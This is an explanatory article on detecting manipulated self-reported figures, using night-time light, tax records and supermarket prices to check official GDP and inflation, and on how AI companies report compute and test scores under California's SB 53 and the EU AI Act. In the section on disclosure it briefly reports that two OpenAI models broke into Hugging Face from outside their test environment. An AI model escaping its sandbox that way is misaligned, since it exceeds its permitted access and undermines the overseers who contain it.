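# Detecting manipulated self-reported figures, and how to check what AI companies report

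## How self-reported figures are distorted, and what AI companies report

A self-reported figure is a number that a government, company or other body publishes about its own performance or compliance with a rule. Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year, is usually self-reported, because the statistical office belongs to the government that voters will judge by the result. Other examples are a factory's emissions report and an AI company's account of how its newest model did on a safety test. The body reporting the figure has a reason to skew it and is often the only party with the raw data.

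Forensic economists, who use data to uncover hidden behaviour, check self-reported figures in two ways. One is to find an independent signal, a measurement related to the reported quantity that the reporter neither produces nor controls. For instance, a weather satellite records a country's night-time light independently of the economic figures its government reports. The other is to search the reported numbers themselves for traces that tampering tends to leave.

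These methods were developed for figures on national accounts, inflation, budgets and pollution, and more recently have been applied to AI. The few companies that build the most capable models publish figures on their computing power, their models' test scores and things that have gone wrong. Since 2025 the European Union and several American states have imposed legal duties covering some of these figures, but nearly all of them still come from the companies.

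### Four ways a figure can mislead

The crudest way to distort a self-reported figure is fabrication, where the reporter publishes a number it knows to be false. In selective reporting, every published number is true, but the reporter leaves out unfavourable ones. A reporter can also use a favourable definition, choosing the most flattering of several defensible ways to measure something. Other distortions are honest errors, caused by faulty instruments, missing returns or arithmetic mistakes. Manipulation means deliberate distortion, which includes fabrication and any omission meant to deceive, but not an openly stated definition, however convenient.

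Outright fabrication seems to be uncommon. *Many shades of wrong* (Aragão and Linsi, 2022) uses documents and interviews with insiders to reconstruct three scandals: Argentina's inflation statistics between 2007 and 2015, Brazil's debt and deficit figures under Dilma Rousseff, and Greece's public finances in the 2000s. Officials rarely published a number they knew no legitimate method could produce. More often they supplied a convenient guess where nobody knew the true value, switched to a method that gave a better result, or rearranged the underlying transactions so that a correct calculation came out well. (Aragão and Linsi use "manipulation" broadly, to cover all of these practices.) Three famous cases are too few to establish how common fabrication is, but they show which practices to check for.

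The choice of method can change a figure greatly. Aragão and Linsi cite a calculation by Damgaard and Elkjaer that foreign direct investors' holdings in unlisted Danish companies are worth between 22 and 156 per cent of Denmark's GDP, depending on which method the statistician follows from a single International Monetary Fund manual. Aragão and Linsi concede that the example may be extreme. Still, an outsider whose estimate was double the official Danish figure could not tell from that gap whether anyone had been dishonest.

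Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training an AI model, has the same looseness. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) asks companies to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. It then lists things they may leave out. Among them are:

- failed experiments and exploratory research;
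- the training of reward models, the auxiliary models that grade a model's answers during training;
- the training of a larger parent model whose outputs teach a smaller one;
- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible.

Companies must, however, count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including samples they discarded. The estimate must be accurate to within 30 per cent, in the company's best judgement. A company could therefore report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25, which is above a legal threshold. An outside estimate that differs from the company's by a quarter is not evidence of manipulation.

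Selective reporting is harder to detect because there is no false number to find. A study by Hollyer and colleagues, included in Aragão and Linsi's survey, found that autocracies report more of their economic data as missing than democracies do. An AI company would be doing the equivalent if it ran twelve benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks on which models are scored) and published only the nine best results. Anyone who re-ran those nine would confirm the published scores but would not learn about the other three.

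### The measurement model

Nearly every test that uses a second measurement rests on two lines of algebra:

reported value = true value + noise + bias

signal = constant × true value + the signal's own noise

Noise is unintentional error that makes some figures too high and others too low. Bias is error that favours the reporter. In an example from *How much should we trust the dictator's GDP growth estimates?*, a research summary from BFI at the University of Chicago, an economy grows by 2 per cent but its government reports 2.7 per cent, a bias of 0.7 percentage points. The constant converts between units, such as from chips to megawatts.

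An analyst first estimates the constant, usually from reporters who have little to gain by exaggerating or whose figures outsiders already check. Dividing the signal by the constant then gives the value that an honest report ought to show. Subtracting this prediction from the reported value leaves the residual:

residual = bias + noise in the report − (signal's noise ÷ constant)

If both kinds of noise average out to zero, the average residual over many reports equals the average bias. A single residual is much less informative. Suppose the noise in the reports has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and the signal's noise, after dividing by the constant, has a standard deviation of 2 points. Honest reporters' residuals then have a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, so a bias of 1 point is hard to distinguish from noise in a single report. Over a hundred reports, the average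 residual has a standard error of only 0.22 points, and the same bias is easy to detect. Economists can often pool data from 150 countries over fifteen years. Only a handful of companies train frontier AI models, so a signal for AI has to be precise enough to be informative about one company at a time.

All of this depends on the signal's errors being unrelated to the reporter's incentive. For example, an analyst might infer the number of chips in a data centre from the cooling equipment on its roof. If the companies keenest to look big also happen to build in hot places, where the same chips need more cooling, the analyst will overestimate their chip counts and their inflated claims will pass the check. If those companies build in cold places instead, the analyst will underestimate their chip counts, and the honest ones among them will look like exaggerators. More data would not help in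 either case, because the error does not average out.

*How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez, 2017) assumes that, absent manipulation, the relation between night-time light and reported GDP should not depend on how democratic a country is. This assumption can't be proved, so Martinez tested whether industrial structure, urbanisation, access to electricity or weak statistical offices could explain the gap between regimes. He also looked for patterns that manipulation predicts and honest error does not. The excess in reported growth is larger before elections and in years when the economy does poorly. It appears in investment and government spending, where the statistics rely on the state's own records, but not in exports and imports, which trading partners also record. A residual that is larger when governments have more reason to exaggerate, and absent where outsiders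 can check the figures, is much better evidence of manipulation than a large residual alone.

This method cannot detect a bias that all reporters share if the analyst sets the constant using only their figures. If every company inflates its figures by a tenth, the constant absorbs the inflation and every residual is zero. For AI companies, the constant should therefore come from another source, such as the chip's specifications or a computing centre that does not need to impress investors.

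### Tests with and without a second measurement

Tests that use only the reported numbers rely on an assumption about what honest figures look like instead of an outside signal. In many collections of numbers that span several orders of magnitude, low leading digits are more common than high ones, which is known as Benford's law. Honest figures also should not bunch just on the favourable side of a threshold, and they should obey the accounting identities that link them. Aragão and Linsi survey examples of each test. Balance-of-payments figures from countries in economic distress violate Benford's law. Poor countries' reported incomes per head bunch around the World Bank's cut-offs for aid. In several EU states, debt and deficit figures do not move together as they should.

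Such tests are cheap and don't require a satellite, but they need many numbers, and even a clear violation doesn't show what the true values were. With a second measurement, the analyst can also estimate the size of the distortion.

But second measurements can contradict one another, as they do for Chinese growth. Two of the studies in the survey compare provincial GDP with electricity and conclude that the provinces overstate growth. A study by Clark and colleagues compares national GDP with night-time light and concludes that the national figure may be too low. Martinez also uses light but finds substantial exaggeration. The results depend heavily on the model used to interpret the signal, so a conclusion based on one signal and one model deserves less confidence than its numerical precision suggests.

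### What a flag is worth

Even a good test flags some honest figures as suspicious. How much these false positives matter depends on the base rate, which is how common manipulation is.

Imagine a test that catches 80 per cent of manipulated figures and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest ones. Apply it to 1,000 figures of which 100, or 10 per cent, are manipulated. It flags 80 of the 100. It also flags 45 of the 900 honest figures. Of 125 flags, 80 are right, or 64 per cent. Now let only 20 of the 1,000 be manipulated. The same test flags 16 of these and 49 of the 980 honest figures, so only 16 flags in 65 are right, about 25 per cent. Nothing about the test has changed. In general, if *p* is the share of manipulated figures, *c* the share of them that the test catches and *f* the share of honest figures that it flags,

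share of flags that are right = *cp* ÷ (*cp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

When 2 per cent of figures are manipulated, catching more of them hardly raises the share of flags that are correct. If a test caught every manipulated figure but still flagged 5 per cent of honest ones, about 29 per cent of its flags would be correct. Cutting false positives from 5 per cent to 1 per cent helps far more, making 62 per cent of flags correct even at the original catch rate.

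Adding a second test of a different kind makes the flags more reliable still. If an analyst keeps only the figures that both tests flag, and the tests err independently, about 13 manipulated and 2 or 3 honest figures remain, so some 84 per cent of the flags are right. But the pair catches only 64 per cent of manipulated figures, where one test caught 80 per cent. It is also easy to overestimate how independent the tests are. If two estimates of a data centre's size both start from the same building permit, for example, they are closer to one test than to two.

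Nobody knows how many of AI companies' published figures are dishonest. A reader who thinks it is one in fifty should interpret a flag quite differently from a reader who thinks it is one in ten. Both should treat the flag as a reason to ask the company for its method before accusing it of anything.

### What AI companies disclose, and to whom

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes how the company tested the model, what scores the model got and which safeguards it has. Some companies also publish risk reports, which use such tests to argue how dangerous their models are. Companies began publishing both voluntarily.

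California has made part of this custom a legal requirement. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. AGORA's archived text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the original run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by reward). Anyone who releases such a model must publish a transparency report, which can be a system card. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they describe and justify the redactions.

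The report does not have to include training compute. Whether the law covers a company therefore depends on a number that the law does not require anyone to publish, and each company determines for itself whether it is covered. When the law was new, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) had to cite outside analysts to say which models exceeded the threshold. The analysts put a few above it, including recent models from OpenAI and xAI. The models of the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below it. The legislature evidently saw this problem, because it required a state department to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions and to consider, among other things, whether parties other than the developer could verify who is covered.

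California also collects some disclosures confidentially. Developers report critical safety incidents, which the statute defines narrowly, to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering them. Large developers also send summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Both go through a portal, described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, that members of the public can also use to report incidents. These filings are exempt from the state's public-records law. From 2027, outsiders will get an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information.

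Two other states, New York and Illinois, have followed California with frontier-AI laws on transparency and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). IAPP's *The new frontier* reports that New York amended its act in March 2026 to bring it close to California's, though with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The federal government has been hostile to the state laws, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes, so the requirements could change.

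The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP. Above that, the law presumes that a general-purpose model is among the most capable and poses "systemic risk". The European Commission expects the company to notify it within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and to give the compute to two significant figures and explain how it estimated the figure. A company that used 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model would therefore be expected to notify the Commission but would have no duty under California's law. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, companies must also keep technical documentation that covers computing resources and energy consumption, give it to the Commission's AI Office on request, and report serious incidents. The public sees little of this, because companies must publish only a summary of the content they used for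 training.

These European duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models itself, order a model off the market and impose fines. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed certain rules for "high-risk" AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028. The Omnibus did not change the date for general-purpose models. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

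Securities filings are subject to older and stricter rules. Companies with shares on an American exchange must disclose their capital spending and large purchase commitments, auditors examine the annual accounts, and investors can sue over material misstatements. These figures are therefore comparatively trustworthy, but they are in dollars. Readers can seldom learn from them how many chips a company is running, and can learn almost nothing about a particular training run.

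Posts by executives and company blogs are at the other end. An executive can announce a cluster of a hundred thousand chips without making clear whether the chips are running, delivered or only on order. But such posts are sometimes the first source of important news. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from outside their test environment. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

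Sources disagree about how much of this anyone checks. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, presents SB 53 as a two-part design in which companies choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify the claims. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had already objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic means of verification, so enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. As the law stands, ARI has the stronger argument. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith, but the prohibition itself provides no way to detect them. California has since legislated on auditors too, but Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, points out that neither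 of the new laws requires a developer to accept an audit. The EU has stronger powers but few people to use them. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit's staff at 36.

### Which way the incentives run

For AI companies, whether the bias term in the model is positive or negative depends on who is reading the figure. The table shows the direction in which each audience gives a company an incentive to distort a figure. A company's inclusion in the table is not evidence that it acted on that incentive.

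| Figure | Audience | Pull | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity (chips, electrical power) | Investors, customers, recruits | Up | Size suggests that the company can build the next leading model |
| Training compute | Regulators | Down, most of all near a threshold | Crossing 10^25 or 10^26 brings legal duties |
| Capability scores | Customers, investors | Up | Scores sell the model |
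| Capability scores | European Commission, when a company contests the "systemic risk" label | Down | The company must show that its model is not among the most capable |
| Danger scores (tests of help with weapons or cyberattacks, for example) | Regulators, the public | Down | A high score can mean costly safeguards or a delayed release |
| Incident counts | Regulators, customers, the public | Down | Each incident invites scrutiny |

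The fourth row, which is easy to overlook, concerns companies above the European threshold. Such a company may argue that its model does not belong with the most advanced. The European Commission puts the burden of proof on the company and asks it to include actual or forecast benchmark results. The same company will have picked its strongest results for the launch announcement, so officials can compare the two selections as a free check.

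The danger row has exceptions, because danger scores are sometimes too high. A company may like being known for having a formidable system, and a cautious safety team may round its estimates up.

Incentives also vary over time. Aragão and Linsi found three recurring triggers for manipulation by governments: hard targets imposed from outside, approaching elections, and financial trouble. The plausible counterparts for an AI company are a compute threshold, a funding round or product launch, and a shortage of cash. The analogy is imperfect because companies face lawsuits and competitors that governments do not, but it suggests which figures to check first.

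When a company has reason to overstate a figure to one audience and understate it to another, the true value tends to lie between the two reports. Suppose a company told investors that a training run took 5 × 10^25 FLOP and notified the Commission of 2.3 × 10^25 for the same model. The gap is wider than a 30 per cent margin allows, so the company must have used two definitions or got one of the figures wrong. The Commission keeps what it collects under these powers confidential, so probably only its own staff could notice the gap.

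## Comparing reported GDP with night-time light

The best-known independent signal of economic growth is the light from towns and roads at night. People use more light as they get richer, satellites record it over almost every inhabited place, and a government cannot easily tamper with the data. But light also changes for reasons unrelated to output, such as new street lamps or a war, and most disputes over the method are about how to correct for these changes.

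### How satellites record light

Until 2013 most of the data on night-time light came from American military weather satellites. The Air Force designed their sensors to find clouds by moonlight, and city lights appeared in the images as a by-product. *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space* (Henderson, Storeygard and Weil, 2012) describes how government scientists turned the images into usable numbers. Each satellite passed over every place on Earth once a night, between 8.30 and 10 p.m. local time. The scientists discarded nights with cloud, a bright moon, a late summer sunset, northern lights or forest fires, and averaged the rest into an annual map. A typical spot had about 39 usable nights a year.

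The map divides the land into cells of a little under one square kilometre at the equator and gives each a whole number from 0, for no light, to 63. Anything brighter than the top of the scale also gets a 63, which researchers call top-coding. The sensors' amplification varied, and the data don't record the settings, so a reading of 30 can mean different brightnesses in different years.

### From light to growth

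Using yearly data from 1992 to 2008, Henderson, Storeygard and Weil regressed the logarithm of each country's GDP on the logarithm of its average light. They included a country effect to control for lasting differences between countries, such as how brightly each one lights its motorways, and a year effect to control for anything that shifts every country's reading at once, such as a new satellite. The regression therefore estimates how much faster a country's reported GDP grows when its light grows faster than the world's.

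The estimated elasticity was about 0.28. A country whose light grows 10 per cent more than average should therefore report GDP growth about 2.7 percentage points above average.

It would be easy to conclude that light hardly responds to the economy. In fact, Henderson and colleagues estimate that light rises by slightly more than 1 per cent for every 1 per cent of true growth. The elasticity in the other direction is low because light is noisy. Suppose, to simplify, that

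light growth = true growth + noise

Then the slope from a regression of GDP growth on light growth is

variance of true growth ÷ (variance of true growth + variance of noise)

On this reading, a slope of 0.28 means that true growth accounts for 28 per cent of the variation in light growth, and noise accounts for the other 72 per cent.

Because night-time light is such a noisy signal, Henderson and his co-authors used it to adjust official GDP growth rather than replace it. For the countries whose statistics the World Bank rates worst, they averaged official growth with the growth that light predicts, giving the two roughly equal weight. Combining two flawed measurements gives a better estimate than using one if their errors are unrelated. Their averages differ from the official figures by up to three percentage points a year. Chen and Nordhaus used a variant of the method and gave light less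 weight.

Most such gaps need not involve dishonesty. Henderson and colleagues cite an International Monetary Fund (IMF) study of Jamaica in the 1990s that used electricity consumption instead of light. Official growth averaged 0.3 per cent a year, which the IMF concluded was 2.7 percentage points too low because statisticians were missing the growth of informal business. Myanmar was more suspicious because its reported GDP grew far faster than its light. Henderson and colleagues remarked that its regime might not mind exaggerating, but they did not pursue the idea.

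### Martinez's test for exaggeration

Martinez used night-time light to test whether autocracies in general exaggerate their GDP. An early version of his study, dated April 2018, reuses the GDP and light data of Henderson and colleagues, for 179 countries from 1992 to 2008, so that nobody could attribute the result to a convenient choice of data. He added an index of political rights and civil liberties from the advocacy group Freedom House, rescaled so that 0 is the most democratic and 6 the most autocratic.

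In his model a government can exaggerate in two ways. It can add a fixed number of points to growth every year, or it can multiply growth by some factor. Writing *a* for the autocracy index,

reported growth = (1 + σ*a*) × honest estimate + θ*a*

where σ measures the proportional exaggeration and θ the fixed addition. Nobody outside the government knows the honest estimate. But the honest estimate and light growth both depend on true growth, so light can stand in for it, and the equation becomes

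reported growth = *k* × light growth + *k*σ × (light growth × *a*) + *c* × *a* + remaining terms

Here *k* is the elasticity of honestly measured GDP to light.

The coefficient on autocracy alone, *c*, combines the fixed addition θ with any difference in how well light captures growth under the two kinds of regime, so it can't isolate exaggeration. If autocracies grow by building steelworks and democracies by opening restaurants, light may follow one kind of growth better than the other, and *c* will differ from zero even if every country reports honestly. When Martinez ran the regression with the autocracy term but without the product term, more autocratic countries reported less growth for a given amount of light. Taken literally, this would mean that autocracies understate their growth. An earlier study by Magee and Doces, with a slightly different specification, had found the opposite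 sign.

The product term, which statisticians call an interaction, avoids this problem. Its coefficient is positive if each additional unit of light goes with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. Multiplying growth by a factor produces that pattern, but a lasting difference in economic structure doesn't. Dividing the interaction's coefficient by the coefficient on light cancels *k* and leaves σ, the rate of exaggeration.

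Martinez estimated the equation in levels, again with country and year effects:

log GDP = country effect + year effect + 0.238 × log light + 0.012 × (log light × index) + terms in the index and its square

Each additional point on the index is associated with a 5 per cent overstatement of growth (0.012 ÷ 0.238 = 0.05). The elasticity for the most autocratic countries is 0.238 + 6 × 0.012 = 0.31, or 1.3 times that for the most democratic ones.

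Other specifications in the 2018 version gave somewhat different results. When Martinez grouped countries into Freedom House's three broad categories, the "not free" ones exaggerated by 11 per cent on average. This average is relatively low because the group includes many milder autocracies. When he allowed each country its own elasticity, so that only changes of regime within a country counted, the factor for the most autocratic score was 1.22, and the evidence was weaker (p = 0.085). Most of the effect comes from countries at the least democratic end of the scale.

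The published study covers 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. According to the Becker Friedman Institute (BFI), its main estimate is that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 per cent. In BFI's example, true growth of 2 per cent is reported as 2.7 per cent. The 35 per cent estimate comes from a different sample than the early version's 5 per cent per point, and the two can't be combined. Martinez told the Harris School of Public Policy (2022) that only five of the 20 fastest-growing countries in this period are democracies according to official figures, but ten are after his adjustment.

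### Exaggeration where nobody can check

A steeper slope in autocracies does not prove manipulation, because differences in how noisy the light data are could also produce it. Noise lowers the estimated elasticity, so a group of countries will have a higher elasticity if its light is less noisy relative to its growth. If true growth accounted for 28 per cent of the variation in light in democracies and 36 per cent in autocracies, the elasticity would be 1.3 times as high in autocracies even if every government reported its growth truthfully. This could happen just because growth is more volatile in autocracies.

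The best evidence against this explanation is that the excess appears in investment and government spending but not in trade. In the 2018 version, it is also missing from private consumption, which household surveys can check. Noise in the light data should lower the elasticity of all these GDP components, so it can't easily explain an excess in only two of them.

The split does less to rule out another innocent explanation, that autocracies really do put more of their growth into public works. Martinez therefore controlled for the composition of GDP, and the gap remained. Besides the effects of elections and bad years, he found a change around the income threshold for grants and cheap loans from the International Development Association, the part of the World Bank that lends to the poorest countries. A government just below the threshold has a reason to look poor, which disappears once the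 country crosses it. Among countries that were eligible at first, the gap between autocracies and democracies appears only after they have crossed the threshold, and there is no obvious reason for the structure of an economy to change at an administrative cut-off.

Outside scrutiny also seems to matter. The 2018 version reports no gap among countries that subscribe to the IMF's Special Data Dissemination Standard, a set of rules on the quality and availability of statistics for countries that want to borrow on international markets. But subscription is voluntary, so either the standard restrains governments or those with little to hide are more willing to join. The exaggeration also persists when statistical offices revise their GDP figures, whereas ordinary errors in early estimates should shrink as better data arrive.

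### Objections about sensors and power grids

Some critics think the light data are too poor to check reported GDP. *Better Night Lights Data, For Longer* (Gibson, 2020) shows that the old satellites recorded blurred images. The maps have cells of about one square kilometre, but the sensor gathered light from at least 25 square kilometres at a time, and errors in location averaged about 3 kilometres. In the 2013 map, small towns around Oxford look five or six times their real size. In London, 77 per cent of the cells have the maximum reading of 63, so Heathrow airport looks no brighter than the suburbs around it.

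Since 2012 a newer instrument, the Visible Infrared Imaging Radiometer Suite (VIIRS), has provided much sharper data without top-coding. Gibson found that VIIRS data had 80 per cent more predictive power for GDP than the older data across almost 300 European regions.

These flaws matter most to researchers who study small areas. Blur moves light from a town into the surrounding fields, but nearly all of it stays inside the same country. Top-coding does affect national totals, because it hides new light in cities that are already bright. But most of those cities are in rich democracies, so GDP there will seem to grow with little growth in light. This raises the measured elasticity of democracies, which biases the comparison against Martinez's finding. His result also held when he accounted for top-coding and changes of satellite.

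*Illuminating the Global South* (Chiovelli, Michalopoulos and colleagues, 2025) corrects the old data for blur, top-coding and differences between satellites. It then uses a machine-learning model, trained on data from 2013, when both instruments were running, to convert VIIRS readings into what the old sensors would have recorded, giving one series from 1992 to 2023. The corrections help a great deal in comparing villages and small districts, but hardly change the relation between light and GDP across whole countries. The elasticity between 1992 and 2019 was about 0.25, close to the 2012 estimate.

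Even with the better data, the estimated elasticity varies. Chiovelli and colleagues find an elasticity of only 0.15 to 0.17 when they follow countries year by year or in five-year averages. With the original VIIRS readings from 2014 to 2019, it was 0.15 for the world and 0.40 for Africa. An analyst converting one country's light into growth could defend any of these values.

Gibson also cites a more worrying result, that differences in light explain 70 per cent of the differences in GDP between American states, but yearly changes in light explain less than 4 per cent of yearly changes in GDP. Nobody suspects the states' imperfect accounts of errors that large, so most of the mismatch must arise because light is a poor measure of yearly growth. Martinez could average out such errors over about 3,000 observations in the early version alone, but an analyst of one country has only a few.

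Differences in electrification could also produce this gap. An autocracy that neglects its countryside might grow without lighting it, and would then report more growth per unit of light than a democracy even if its figures were accurate. If the neglect is constant, the country effect and the autocracy terms absorb it. It biases the interaction between light and autocracy only if autocracies electrify less than democracies for each additional unit of growth. The gap remained when Martinez controlled for electricity access, urbanisation and the spatial concentration of activity.

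His estimates still use data from the old satellites, because the published sample ends in 2013. The merged series would add another ten years of data, which would make it possible to test properly whether the gap persists.

### The dispute over Chinese growth

The conflicting results on Chinese growth are part of an old dispute, and Martinez cites both sides. Rawski, Young and Maddison argued that official figures overstated growth. Others, including Holz as well as Nakamura and colleagues, either found no evidence of manipulation or thought the figures might understate growth.

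According to official figures, China's economy became at least 3.3 times as large between 1992 and 2008, growing by more than 1.2 log points. In the 2018 version, Martinez's own correction reduces this growth to slightly under 0.9 log points, which means the economy became less than 2.5 times as large. The correction applies the average exaggeration of similarly autocratic countries to China, so it will be wrong if the Chinese government is either more or less honest than those governments are on average.

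*A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* checks reported GDP against China's own value-added tax records. Local governments can inflate the output they report, and the national statistics bureau adjusts for this when it compiles the total. The study uses the tax records to re-estimate the output of industrial, construction, wholesale and retail firms, and concludes that the bureau's adjustments after 2008 were too small. Its estimate of growth from 2010 to 2016 is 1.8 percentage points below the official rate. Firms can pay less tax by declaring less, but a constant rate of evasion would not affect estimated growth. Officials would also find it hard to add invented sales to the tax records, because they would have to account for the unpaid tax.

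The two camps may both be partly right. Whether the national figure is too high depends on how much of the provinces' exaggeration the bureau removes, which can change over time. Some work defending the official figures, such as Holz's 2006 study, predates the years in which the tax records show a gap. For 2010 to 2016, the tax evidence is more persuasive than anything based on light, because it measures output in money and doesn't require an elasticity to convert light into output.

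### Did Russia's economy shrink?

In May 2026 Sweden's foreign minister wrote that Russia claims its economy grew by around 13 per cent between 2020 and 2024, but that Sweden estimates from night-time light that it shrank by around 8 per cent (Malmer Stenergard, 2026, *I’m the Foreign Minister of Sweden. Don’t Overestimate Russia*). She mentions that the government commissioned several studies of Russia's statistics and admits that not everyone agrees with its assessment. But she does not identify a study behind the 8 per cent, or give the fall in light or the elasticity used to convert that fall into a change in GDP.

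If she is right, Russia's official GDP for 2024 is about 23 per cent too high relative to 2020 (1.13 ÷ 0.92 = 1.23). That is far more than Martinez's result suggests. Official growth of 13 per cent over four years is about 3.1 per cent a year. If Russia had exaggerated that growth by the 35 per cent he finds for autocracies, its true growth would have been 2.3 per cent a year, or between 9 and 10 per cent in total. Proportional exaggeration cannot turn a contraction into growth, because multiplying a negative number by 1.35 makes it more negative. The Swedish claim requires the fixed kind of exaggeration, which Martinez's interaction does not measure.

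The conversion from light to GDP is also very uncertain. With an elasticity of 0.28, a 26 per cent fall in light corresponds to an 8 per cent fall in GDP. With the elasticity of 0.15 that Chiovelli and colleagues found for 2014 to 2019, it corresponds to a fall of only about 4 per cent.

The estimate also depends on whether the Swedish analysts included the year effect. The published elasticities describe how a country does relative to the rest of the world. Suppose world GDP grew by 10 per cent over the four years while the world's light stayed the same. A country whose light fell by 26 per cent would then have done 8 per cent worse than the world, and its own economy would have grown by about 1 per cent. An analyst who left out the year effect would report an 8 per cent contraction from the same data.

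Starting the comparison in 2020 creates another difficulty, because the pandemic had depressed output that year. Part of Russia's official growth is recovery from that low, and light may have missed both the fall and the rebound because street lamps stay on during a lockdown. Chiovelli and colleagues ended their long comparison in 2019 to avoid this problem.

VIIRS hardly registers blue light, and white LEDs emit much more of it than the orange sodium lamps they replace, so a city that modernises its street lighting can look dimmer from orbit even if it is no darker on the ground. *Russia's economy is much worse than it seems* (Ma, 2026) reports that Ukrainian drones are hitting Russian cities far from the front, and a city that switches off lights to hide from drones will look poorer than it is. Northern countries are also hard to measure in peacetime. Gibson notes that VIIRS has data for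 northern Europe in only six months of the year, mostly in winter. Northern lights, fires and gas flares are all common in Russia, and Gibson notes that the monthly files include them unless someone removes them.

These problems apply especially to a comparison that Sweden's finance minister, Elisabeth Svantesson, made at Davos. According to Xataka On's *Sweden Doubted Russia’s Economic Data*, she pointed out that Moscow looked dimmer in 2023 than in 2021. We can't tell from two images of one city whether the dimming came from a recession or a change of street lamps.

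Even perfect light data might diverge from honestly reported GDP in a war economy. Artillery shells and soldiers' pay count towards GDP, but they don't light up shops or suburbs. If Russia moved workers from civilian businesses into arms factories running day and night, measured output could rise while its cities became darker. The official growth figure could then be accurate and still be a poor guide to how Russians live.

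Larger studies of Russian light support a weaker conclusion than Malmer Stenergard's. Executive Digest's *A economia russa parece resistir nos números* (2026) describes a study that used NASA images of more than a thousand Russian cities and concluded that economic activity had slowed significantly since the full-scale invasion, which is compatible with some growth. The Leap Journal (2025), summarising a study of Russia and Ukraine by Hande, Patnaik, Shah and Thomas, describes the idea that light is an easy measure of economic activity as only a "simple economists' dream".

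There are other reasons to distrust Russia's official figures. The Stockholm Institute of Transition Economics judged the country's inflation and growth numbers too optimistic in a report for the Swedish government, according to FREE Policy Briefs' *The Russian Economy in the Fog of War* (2024). NDTV reports that nearly 500 datasets disappeared from official sites over two years, and that agencies stopped publishing detailed foreign trade and oil production figures, which outsiders could have used as a check. Economists inside Russia have also begun to question the data. The Moscow Times' *Russian Economists Raise Questions Over Industrial Output Data* (2026) describes growing discrepancies between official industrial output and independent estimates.

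Understated inflation is the most plausible way to hide a contraction on the scale Sweden alleges. Statisticians calculate real growth by removing price increases from the growth of spending, so every point of inflation they miss adds about a point to reported real growth. To turn an 8 per cent fall into a 13 per cent rise this way, Russia would have had to understate inflation by about five points a year for four years. Sweden's military intelligence chief, Thomas Nilsson, believes inflation in 2026 is around 15 per cent. Econbrowser's *How Badly Is the Russian Economy Doing?* (2026) compares this with an official rate of 5.9 per cent. A gap of about nine points in all four years would be more than enough to hide the alleged fall.

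But Malmer Stenergard's evidence for hidden inflation is weak. In 2024 the central bank raised its interest rate to 21 per cent when reported inflation was around 10 per cent, and Malmer Stenergard infers that true inflation was higher. However, a central bank trying to reduce inflation normally sets its rate above inflation, so the gap could equally reflect ordinary monetary policy.

Independent economists have been cautious. An Econbrowser post answers the question in its title with "Nobody knows". A reader's comment there quotes Alexander Kolyandr of the Centre for European Policy Analysis, who called Nilsson's account of systematic manipulation "less than convincing" a month before the 8 per cent figure appeared.

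Russia's official growth figure is probably too high, but the published evidence is not enough to establish that the economy shrank. Henderson and colleagues would take a weighted average of the official and light-based estimates. Equal weights, which they reserve for countries with very poor statistics, give growth of about 2 per cent over the four years, or half a per cent a year. The light-based estimate should get more weight if the Russian government is falsifying its accounts, and less if blackouts and new lamps explain the dimming. The average falls below zero only when the light-based estimate gets at least about 60 per cent of the weight.

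## Checking official figures against prices, trade, deaths and pollution measured by others

Night-time light tracks GDP so loosely that economists need thousands of observations to learn much from it. For narrower quantities, someone else often has a record of almost the same thing. Supermarkets record prices that go into an inflation rate, and customs offices in the exporting and importing countries record the same shipments. Most of the analyst's work is making the two records comparable, and the method depends on the quantity.

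### Argentine inflation and supermarket prices

In January 2007 Argentina's government took control of the national statistics institute and fired the people who calculated the consumer price index. Official inflation stayed below 10 per cent that year, although surveys of expected inflation reached 30 per cent. The government rejected private estimates, saying they were based on too few prices, and in 2011 it threatened to fine and imprison several of the economists who published them.

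Cavallo (2013), in *Online and official price indexes*, used a much larger sample that the government couldn't interfere with. From October 2007 to March 2011, software recorded the price of every product on the website of Argentina's largest supermarket each day. Supermarkets don't sell housing or bus tickets, so he compared the results only with the official price series for food, drink and household goods. He averaged the price changes within each category, such as milk, and combined the categories using the statistics institute's weights. Because both indexes covered the same kinds of goods and used the same weights, a lasting gap between them should come from the prices themselves.

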